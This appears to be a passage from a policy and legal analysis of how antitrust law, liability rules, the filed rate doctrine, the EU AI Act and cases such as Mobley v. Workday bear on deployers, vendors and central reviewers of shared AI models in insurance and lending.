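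In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that included no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage could train its models on landlords' nonpublic data only if the data were at least twelve months old, and its software could not use competitors' nonpublic data when recommending a rent. The models could not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

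These terms somewhat resemble ISO's practice of working from past claims and leaving final rates to each insurer. But ISO produces loss costs for territories within a state, and the settlement would bar RealPage from doing the same with rents. State regulators also review ISO's figures, whereas RealPage's needed no one's approval.

An insurance vendor would look more like ISO if it trained a model on its customers' past claims, and more like RealPage if it used their current quotes to tell each of them what to charge. In the second case, the insurers could still try to rely on McCarran-Ferguson.

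### Four things a reviewing group might do

Suppose twenty competing banks use the same foundation model to assess loan applications and want to review it together. They have no antitrust exemption, so what they share and agree on matters even more than it does for insurers.

Sharing test results is the easiest step to defend. If the banks report how often the model misreads a pay slip, they are exchanging facts about a product they buy, much as insurers pool past claims. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the banks could show that the exchange helped them find faults. The risk rises if the results also reveal each bank's interest rates or cutoff for refusing a loan. Insurers face a similar risk when they test a pricing model, because a table comparing predictions with claims could show competitors where each insurer is losing money.

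A neutral reviewer can reduce this risk by collecting the results and releasing only combined figures. Until 2023, federal guidelines for health care offered a safety zone for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute to each figure, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies have withdrawn those guidelines, and the RealPage settlement requires much older data, but the conditions are still a sensible starting point. The ten hospitals in the earlier example, with 300 medical summaries each, would easily meet the numerical limits, since each would supply 10% of the total. Their error rates are also much less sensitive than prices.

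Agreeing on a common test is usually lawful too, but whoever controls the test can use it against a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld the antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies. An established AI vendor could try something similar by filling a testing committee with its customers and choosing tasks on which a competitor's newer model does badly.

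The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives some protection to organizations that write standards through open procedures, with balanced participation and a right of appeal. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying organization's work on standards, including its use of them to assess products. If the organization has notified the federal agencies, it can also avoid triple damages. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, or exchanges of information about prices, so the banks would still have to be careful. A test should also leave room for new methods. GAO's experts worried that standard risk classes could limit innovation in insurance, and a test that rewards a model for agreeing with existing models could do the same.

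It is much more dangerous for deployers to agree not to buy a model that failed the test, even if the test was good. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) concerned an association that tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer alleged that the association had refused to approve its heater without using objective standards, that competitors had influenced the decision, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for the heater. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct, if proved, would be illegal. Later decisions have limited the kinds of boycott that are illegal per se, but twenty large banks could still do a vendor great harm by jointly rejecting it.

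The banks can get most of the benefit without this agreement. The reviewer can publish the model's results, and each bank can decide for itself whether to keep using the model. Most banks may well drop a model that fails badly, but making the same decision from the same evidence is not in itself an agreement. A rule like ISO's that no member has to follow the reviewer's findings would help keep those decisions separate. The banks should also avoid identical contracts that automatically cut off any model the reviewer fails, for the reason Felstead gives about labs that share an auditor.

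Insurers could not safely rely on their antitrust exemption if they jointly refused to license a faulty pricing model. Under *Hartford Fire*, the refusal might not count as a boycott, especially if they kept buying the vendor's other products. But the exemption covers only the business of insurance, and buying software from an outside vendor may not qualify. AHIP's proposed approved list would be safer if a state ran it, because insurers that avoided unlisted vendors would be responding to a public decision rather than a private agreement.

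Exchanging prices or deployment plans carries the most risk and contributes almost nothing to a review. A reviewer can find out whether a model misreads pay slips without telling one bank what another charges. Exchanging prices is not always illegal, but it is often good evidence of an agreement to fix them, which is illegal per se. Sharing deployment plans can also help banks coordinate. If all twenty banks learn that none of the others will launch a faster loan service before June, each can delay its own without losing customers.

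The hard case is an emergency. If the reviewer discovers that the model has started rejecting every applicant from one city, it needs to warn all twenty banks at once, and most of them will probably stop using the model that day. The reviewer can describe the fault and how to check for it, but it should let each bank decide what to do and should not tell any bank what the others plan to do.

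## Who answers when a reviewed model causes harm

A quick warning could stop the banks from rejecting more people from that city, but anyone already denied a loan would want compensation. The bank could blame the model's provider, the provider could point to a favorable review, and the reviewer could reply that it had never seen the bank's loan system. Insurance regulators mostly avoid this argument by holding the deployer responsible for everything.

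### What insurers and vendors would promise

Under the NAIC's July 2026 draft, insurers would still have to validate and monitor the outside models they use, and make sure that any data they buy are complete and accurate enough for the purpose. Jason Lapham, who chairs the working group, told a July meeting that a vendor's registration would not replace this work, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

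Registered vendors would also promise, in an annual attestation, that their models comply with the law wherever insurers use them. Vendors objected in August that they could not control this. Like Microsoft, Laura Panesso of Verisk, ISO's parent company, said a vendor may not know exactly how a particular insurer uses its product. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI said one company can use a model lawfully while another uses the same model unlawfully. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, replied that regulators want vendors to sign off on what they build because vendors have far more staff than regulators do.

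Rehor was willing for vendors to attest that the product they license is compliant, and insurers could then attest to how they use it. This division is sensible, but a customer could still be overcharged even if both attestations were true. Suppose a vendor's model returns the code 999 when it cannot score a house, and an insurer's software treats 999 as the highest possible risk. The model works as documented, and the insurer's rating plan is lawful as written. Eric Ellsworth, the consumer advocate, asked whether the framework would have vendors and insurers test their systems together, since consumers often suffer when a problem involves more than one company. Lapham asked him to follow up in writing.

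It is unclear what a vendor would risk by signing an attestation. The draft sets no penalty for a false one, and a vendor that doesn't register makes no attestation. Regulators could bar insurers from using a vendor's model, but the draft provides for this only when the vendor withholds information. An insurer could sue a vendor that had misled it, although software contracts often cap damages at roughly the fees paid. An overcharged homeowner has no contract with the vendor.

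A central reviewer might risk even less. The NAIC's own review team gives no warranty, and courts have hesitated to make reviewers pay strangers who rely on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified a company's balance sheet, and a lender relied on it and lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence, because otherwise they could face unlimited claims from people they had never dealt with. But in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, which had endorsed the shoes with its seal. A body that reviews a model for twenty named insurers knows who will rely on its review, so it would find it harder to avoid liability than the accountants did.

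### What a small insurer can check

Insurers are responsible for validating models they often can't inspect. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania said insurers there do not have access to vendors' data sets and model details. He presented the registry as a way for vendors to give regulators this information without giving it to insurers. That would help regulators but not an insurer trying to validate the model. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC said its members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors, so the problem may not be universal.

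Even with full access, a small insurer would have too little data. Suppose an insurer with 2,000 houses wants to check a model's predictions for the 200 oldest. If one in twenty of these houses has a claim each year, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year, typically give or take about three by chance. A model that predicts 13 claims overstates the risk by 30%, but the insurer could hardly detect that from one year of claims. The error would be fairly clear after five years, but the owners would have overpaid the whole time.

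Some useful checks need much less data. Even a very small insurer can confirm the facts about a sample of houses, count how often scores are missing, and look for patterns in complaints. The American InsurTech Council proposed scaling insurers' duties to their size, and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked regulators to recognize the practical limits of insurers' oversight and support good-faith efforts. Lighter paperwork for small insurers is reasonable, but their customers need accurate prices as much as other insurers' customers do, so the vendor or a central reviewer would have to supply the evidence that a small insurer can't.

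AHIP asked whether an approved vendor would itself become responsible for compliance. In the same comments, published with ACLI's, AHIP also wanted insurers to be able to rely on a vendor's statement that it had registered, without verifying it. The July draft does not involve approval, but the question would arise again under any scheme that approved models. Approval saves insurers little if they stay fully responsible, but moving responsibility to the vendor gives them less reason to look for faults that only they can find.

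### The filed rate doctrine

Approval already protects insurers from some claims for damages. Under the *filed rate doctrine*, a customer generally cannot recover damages by arguing that a rate on file with a regulator was too high. The doctrine comes from *Keogh v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1922), in which a shipper accused railroads of conspiring to fix freight rates. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages even if they had, because federal regulators had approved the rates. Many courts now apply the doctrine to insurance rates on file with a state.

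Courts usually give two reasons against awarding damages. Damages would leave the customer who sued paying less than everyone else on the same filed rate, which rate laws are meant to prevent. A court would also have to work out what rate the regulator should have allowed, and regulators are better at this than judges.

Suppose a homeowner pays insurer A's rate of $308 from the earlier example and can show that ISO should have assumed a trend of 3% a year instead of 5%, which would have made the rate about $12 lower. A court that applies the doctrine would probably dismiss a claim for the $12 without deciding which trend was right. The homeowner could complain to the regulator, who could lower future rates. If twenty insurers had adopted the same loss cost, none of their customers could recover damages either. The doctrine makes customers pay for a central reviewer's mistake, though they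 had no part in the review.

The doctrine protects an insurer only if it charges the filed rate, so an insurer that records the wrong type of roof or adds a charge that is not in its filing gets no protection. The doctrine also doesn't stop regulators and prosecutors from acting against the insurer. Courts disagree about how closely a regulator must have reviewed a rate for the doctrine to apply. In *Brown v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to rates that states had not meaningfully reviewed. Another appeals court held in *McCray v. Fidelity National Title Insurance* (2012) that such a review was unnecessary. If an Iowa loss cost took effect only because the commissioner let the waiting period run out, its protection could depend on which court heard the case. The approach in *Brown* seems better, since a court has little reason to defer to a regulator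 who never evaluated the rate.

In *Saunders v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, Missouri homeowners brought federal civil rights claims alleging that insurers charged more in minority neighborhoods. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the filed rate doctrine did not by itself defeat the claims, but in 2008 it upheld the dismissal of the case because the claims would interfere with Missouri's regulation of rates.

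A vendor might also be able to use the doctrine. In *Rothstein v. Balboa Insurance* (2015), homeowners had paid for insurance through the company that handled their mortgages. The court applied the doctrine despite this intermediary because the homeowners were still challenging a filed rate. A vendor whose model helped produce the rate could argue that a suit against it does the same.

Most deployers of foundation models have nothing equivalent. A hospital or a luggage company doesn't file its chatbot's answers with a regulator, so a favorable review is only evidence that the deployer acted carefully. Stronger protection would require new law.

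### What the public can see of a shared filing

Under the filed rate doctrine, customers take complaints about rates to the regulator, so they need enough information to make one. A Florida case about workers' compensation insurance, which covers employees' injuries on the job, shows how little of a shared filer's work may be open to them. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), a rating organization that operates in more than forty states, files rates for most of Florida's workers' compensation insurers.

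In 2016, Florida's supreme court struck down a limit on the fees of injured workers' lawyers, and NCCI proposed raising workers' compensation insurance rates by 17.1%. It raised the proposed increase to 19.6% after a second decision let some workers receive benefits for longer. James Fee, a lawyer whose firm bought this insurance, asked for all the pertinent information behind NCCI's filings. NCCI gave him what it had given the state, and he sued.

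The state held its four-hour public hearing as planned, and everyone who had signed up spoke, including an actuary Fee had hired. The state then rejected the 19.6% increase as unjustified and approved 14.5%. A trial judge declared the approval void, finding that NCCI and the state had violated Florida's open-meetings law and that NCCI had wrongly refused Fee access to records.

The appeals court reversed the whole decision on May 9, 2017. Rowe (2017) explained for the court in *National Council on Compensation Insurance v. Fee* that the law opens a rating organization's meetings to the public only when a committee responsible for workers' compensation rates meets to discuss them. NCCI had such committees, made up of representatives of competing insurers, until it abolished them in 1991. By 2016, one actuary decided what to propose for Florida. His colleagues challenged his conclusions at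 internal meetings but had no authority over the result, and the court held that one person is not a committee. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the 14.5% increase stayed in place.

The public could therefore see the filing and the state's decision, but not the discussions that led to the proposal. If the state asks to examine the underlying statistics, those are also exempt from disclosure. Policyholders have a right to pertinent information about a rate that affects them, but the court held that this right applies only once the rate is in effect. Fee's request came too early to qualify, although the information would have been most useful to him then.

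Although the discussions were private, the state still cut the proposed increase by about a quarter. Privacy also let actuaries criticize each other's work freely. Still, it is odd that the public can see less because one person makes the decision instead of a committee. A central reviewer of AI models could avoid open meetings the same way, by letting one employee make the final decision. A requirement to publish its tests, results and reasons would be harder to avoid than a rule about meetings.

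Rowe also noted that the open-meetings law can cover a private organization if a public agency delegates its public function to that organization. NCCI only proposed rates, and the state kept the power to reject them. A private certifier whose approval automatically protected companies from lawsuits would have more power than NCCI, so it might have more difficulty keeping its meetings closed in Florida.

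### How the EU divides responsibility

Besides regulating foundation model providers, the EU's AI Act sets duties for the companies that build and use products based on their models. The strictest of these duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance. Home insurance is not on the list, so these duties would not apply to our twenty insurers' model.

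A high-risk system's provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and document how it works. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. The deployer must also make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

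Article 25 moves the provider's duties to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that took a general-purpose chatbot and made it assess loan applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A foundation model company can therefore limit its exposure with a sentence in its terms of use, though it may lose customers.

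Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that retrains a foundation model counts as the provider of the modified model only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. A bank that fine-tuned a model on its past loans would use far less, so it would not have to answer for the foundation model. It would still have to answer for its lending system.

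The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring. The duties of foundation model providers have applied since August 2025, so for now European law requires more of the company that makes the model than of the bank that uses it for lending.

The Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't compensate their victims. The Commission gave up on a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, but it only compensates people for physical or psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone denied a loan because of discrimination would have to rely on other laws and probably sue the bank.

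### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering whether a vendor can be directly liable for discrimination when other companies use its software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

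The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In July 2024, Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Proskauer explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates to Workday's tools.

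The court contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40. The spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision and is not the employer's agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, describes how the court applied this distinction in May 2025, when it let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination claim. The group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's own AI features, so applicants whom an employer screened out purely by its own criteria cannot join.

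*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. The court has not decided whether the company's hiring tools discriminate, and it will hear arguments in March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a full class action.

The rulings on evidence may matter as much to deployers as the rulings on liability. In May 2026 the court held that Workday could keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. As Strydom points out, an employer can't assume that it will be able to use the vendor's tests in its own defense. An independent review that deployers had a contractual right to use in court would be more useful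 to them than the vendor's tests, even if it tested nothing new.

It isn't clear how the spreadsheet comparison would apply to a foundation model. Like the spreadsheet's maker, the model's provider may not know that a customer is using it to choose employees or borrowers. But a spreadsheet only applies a rule that the employer has written, while a foundation model can evaluate an applicant without such a rule. Even if a court held the provider liable, the employer would normally remain liable too, because using an agent does not excuse the company that appointed it.

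### Protection for certified models

Some people want the law to protect companies whose models pass an independent review. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Early versions gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the idea, has since promoted bills in other states that would license similar certifiers, called "independent verification organizations."

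A complete defense ends the case once the developer shows that it had a valid certificate. Under a weaker protection, a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, but the injured person can try to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that the developer hid a bad test result from the certifier.

Supporters argue that developers can't tell today what a court will later consider reasonable care. A certificate would give them a definite standard to meet, and specialists could update that standard faster than a legislature could. The certificate would also give developers a reason to invite outside scrutiny. A company that commissions a frank review now creates a document that plaintiffs may use against it, and is therefore tempted to have lawyers direct the testing and keep the results confidential, as Workday did.

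The main argument against protection is that it removes a reason to be careful just where a reviewer is likely to miss something. A developer that has passed every required test gains little legally from looking for faults those tests don't cover, although it may still worry about its reputation. People harmed by such a fault may get no compensation. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers also have an incentive to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A state could revoke a lax certifier's license, but probably only after its approvals had caused some harm.

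One compromise is to make the protection depend on the depth of the review, as the law does for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's state-law claims that it was unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of that kind. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through a quicker process, which averaged 20 hours and mainly checked that a device was equivalent to an existing one. Many AI reviews are voluntary and go out of date within weeks, so the case for complete protection seems weak at present.

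The certificate also has to cover the harm in question. In the NAIC debate, the American InsurTech Council proposed safe harbors for vendors with common information-security certificates, such as SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, and for vendors that federal agencies already regulate. But a vendor may keep customers' records secure and still sell a model that prices their home insurance unfairly.

The government can offer narrower protection to encourage disclosure. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials from President Trump's AI task force advised agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least twelve months, hoping that AI companies would report more of them. This is easier to justify than protecting a company because it once passed a test, since the public gets information in return. But if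 the limits covered every incident, a company would escape penalties even for incidents it caused through carelessness.

### A bank's lending assistant

Suppose an American bank builds a lending assistant on a foundation model that a central reviewer has approved. The assistant reads each application, summarizes the applicant's finances and recommends whether to lend. It treats disability benefits as less reliable than wages. The bank follows its advice, and so refuses people on benefits whose finances are otherwise as good as those of the people it accepts. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

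The base model may have discounted benefit income from the start, or the provider may have introduced the fault in an unannounced update. The bank may have caused it by fine-tuning the model on old decisions by loan officers who distrusted benefit income. The reviewer may also have tested the model for bias by race and sex but not by source of income. In that case the base model would still be the source of the fault, but the reviewer would have missed a chance to catch it.

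The bank can often tell these causes apart. It could prepare several hundred pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant receives wages and the other receives the same amount in benefits. If the original model treats each pair alike and the fine-tuned one does not, the bank's training caused the difference. If an older version passes and the current one fails, the update caused it. This works only if the provider has kept the older version and the bank has recorded which version it used.

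Who pays depends on the legal rule:

| Cause | Full deployer liability | Safe harbor | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Bank | Nobody | Mostly the provider |
| Unannounced update | Bank | Provider | Mostly the provider |
| Bank's fine-tuning | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Base model fault that an omitted test would have caught | Bank | Nobody | Provider, and the reviewer if it was careless |

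*Full deployer liability* is closest to the NAIC draft and to current lending law. The bank pays the applicants whatever caused the harm, and it might not be able to make the provider contribute unless their contract allows it. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable for pay discrimination had no general right to make the unions that had agreed to the pay rates share the cost. A court might treat lending discrimination the same way.

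The safe harbor in the table is a hypothetical federal law that protects the provider, and any bank using the approved version unchanged, from claims about faults in the model. A state could not excuse the bank from a federal discrimination claim, and the protection in SB 813 covered other kinds of harm. An unannounced update falls outside the approval, so the provider loses its protection. The law would also have to specify whether a bank that didn't know about the update keeps its protection, and the table is based on the assumption that it does.

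Under shared liability, the bank compensates the applicants first and then divides the cost with the others according to fault. The bank might owe part of the cost even for a flaw in the base model if it never ran the simple test with paired applications. The reviewer's share for omitting the test would depend on what it had promised. A reviewer that claimed to have checked the model against lending law should have tested how the model treats benefits, since the statute names public assistance. If the reviewer had stated plainly in its report that it had not run this test, the bank would have known to run it.

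### How each rule changes the incentives

Suppose twenty banks use this foundation model, and it has a 5% chance of having the fault. The fault would cost applicants at each bank $1 million. A bank can reliably find the fault with its own $30,000 test, and the central reviewer can do so for all twenty with a single $40,000 test.

If banks are fully liable, each will spend $30,000 on testing to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. The applicants are safe, but the banks together spend $600,000 on largely duplicate tests. They would do much better to pay $2,000 each for the central test. The provider has a commercial reason to fix the fault, but it doesn't owe the applicants anything.

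With the safe harbor, an approved base model creates no expected liability for the banks, so they have no legal reason to spend the $30,000. This is the cheapest arrangement if the reviewer runs its $40,000 test. If it doesn't, applicants at the twenty banks face a combined expected loss of $1 million, and nobody has to compensate them.

Shared liability works well only if each party pays for the losses it causes. Suppose the law instead split every loss equally between the bank and the provider. The provider's half of the expected loss from the base model would be $500,000, so it would pay for the $40,000 test. But suppose each bank's fine-tuning also has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The bank's half of that expected loss would be only $25,000, so it would not pay $30,000 to test for a fault that only it could find. If the bank had to bear the full expected loss of $50,000, it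 would test.

Making the reviewer liable could also make reviews more expensive. Suppose it charges $200,000 for a full review and has a 1% chance of carelessly missing a fault that costs applicants $20 million. If it had to cover the full loss, its expected liability would equal its fee, so it would probably double the price or decline the work. It might also go bankrupt before the applicants received much. A limit on its liability, backed by insurance, would keep reviews affordable while still giving the reviewer a reason to be careful. The provider or the banks would have to cover losses above the limit.

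For the applicants, the most important question is whom they can claim from first. They usually know that the bank refused them, but not which model it used, when the provider updated it or what the reviewer tested. If the bank pays first, they don't have to find out. Under the safe harbor, they might spend a year establishing the cause and then learn that the law protects everyone responsible.

The companies would still argue among themselves about the cause, and the one that kept the worst records could benefit. For example, a provider that had deleted the old version could deny that its update changed anything. One remedy is to presume that a company caused the fault if it failed to keep the records that would have settled the question. The provider would then have to keep old versions, the bank its logs and training data, and the reviewer a list of the tests it had run.
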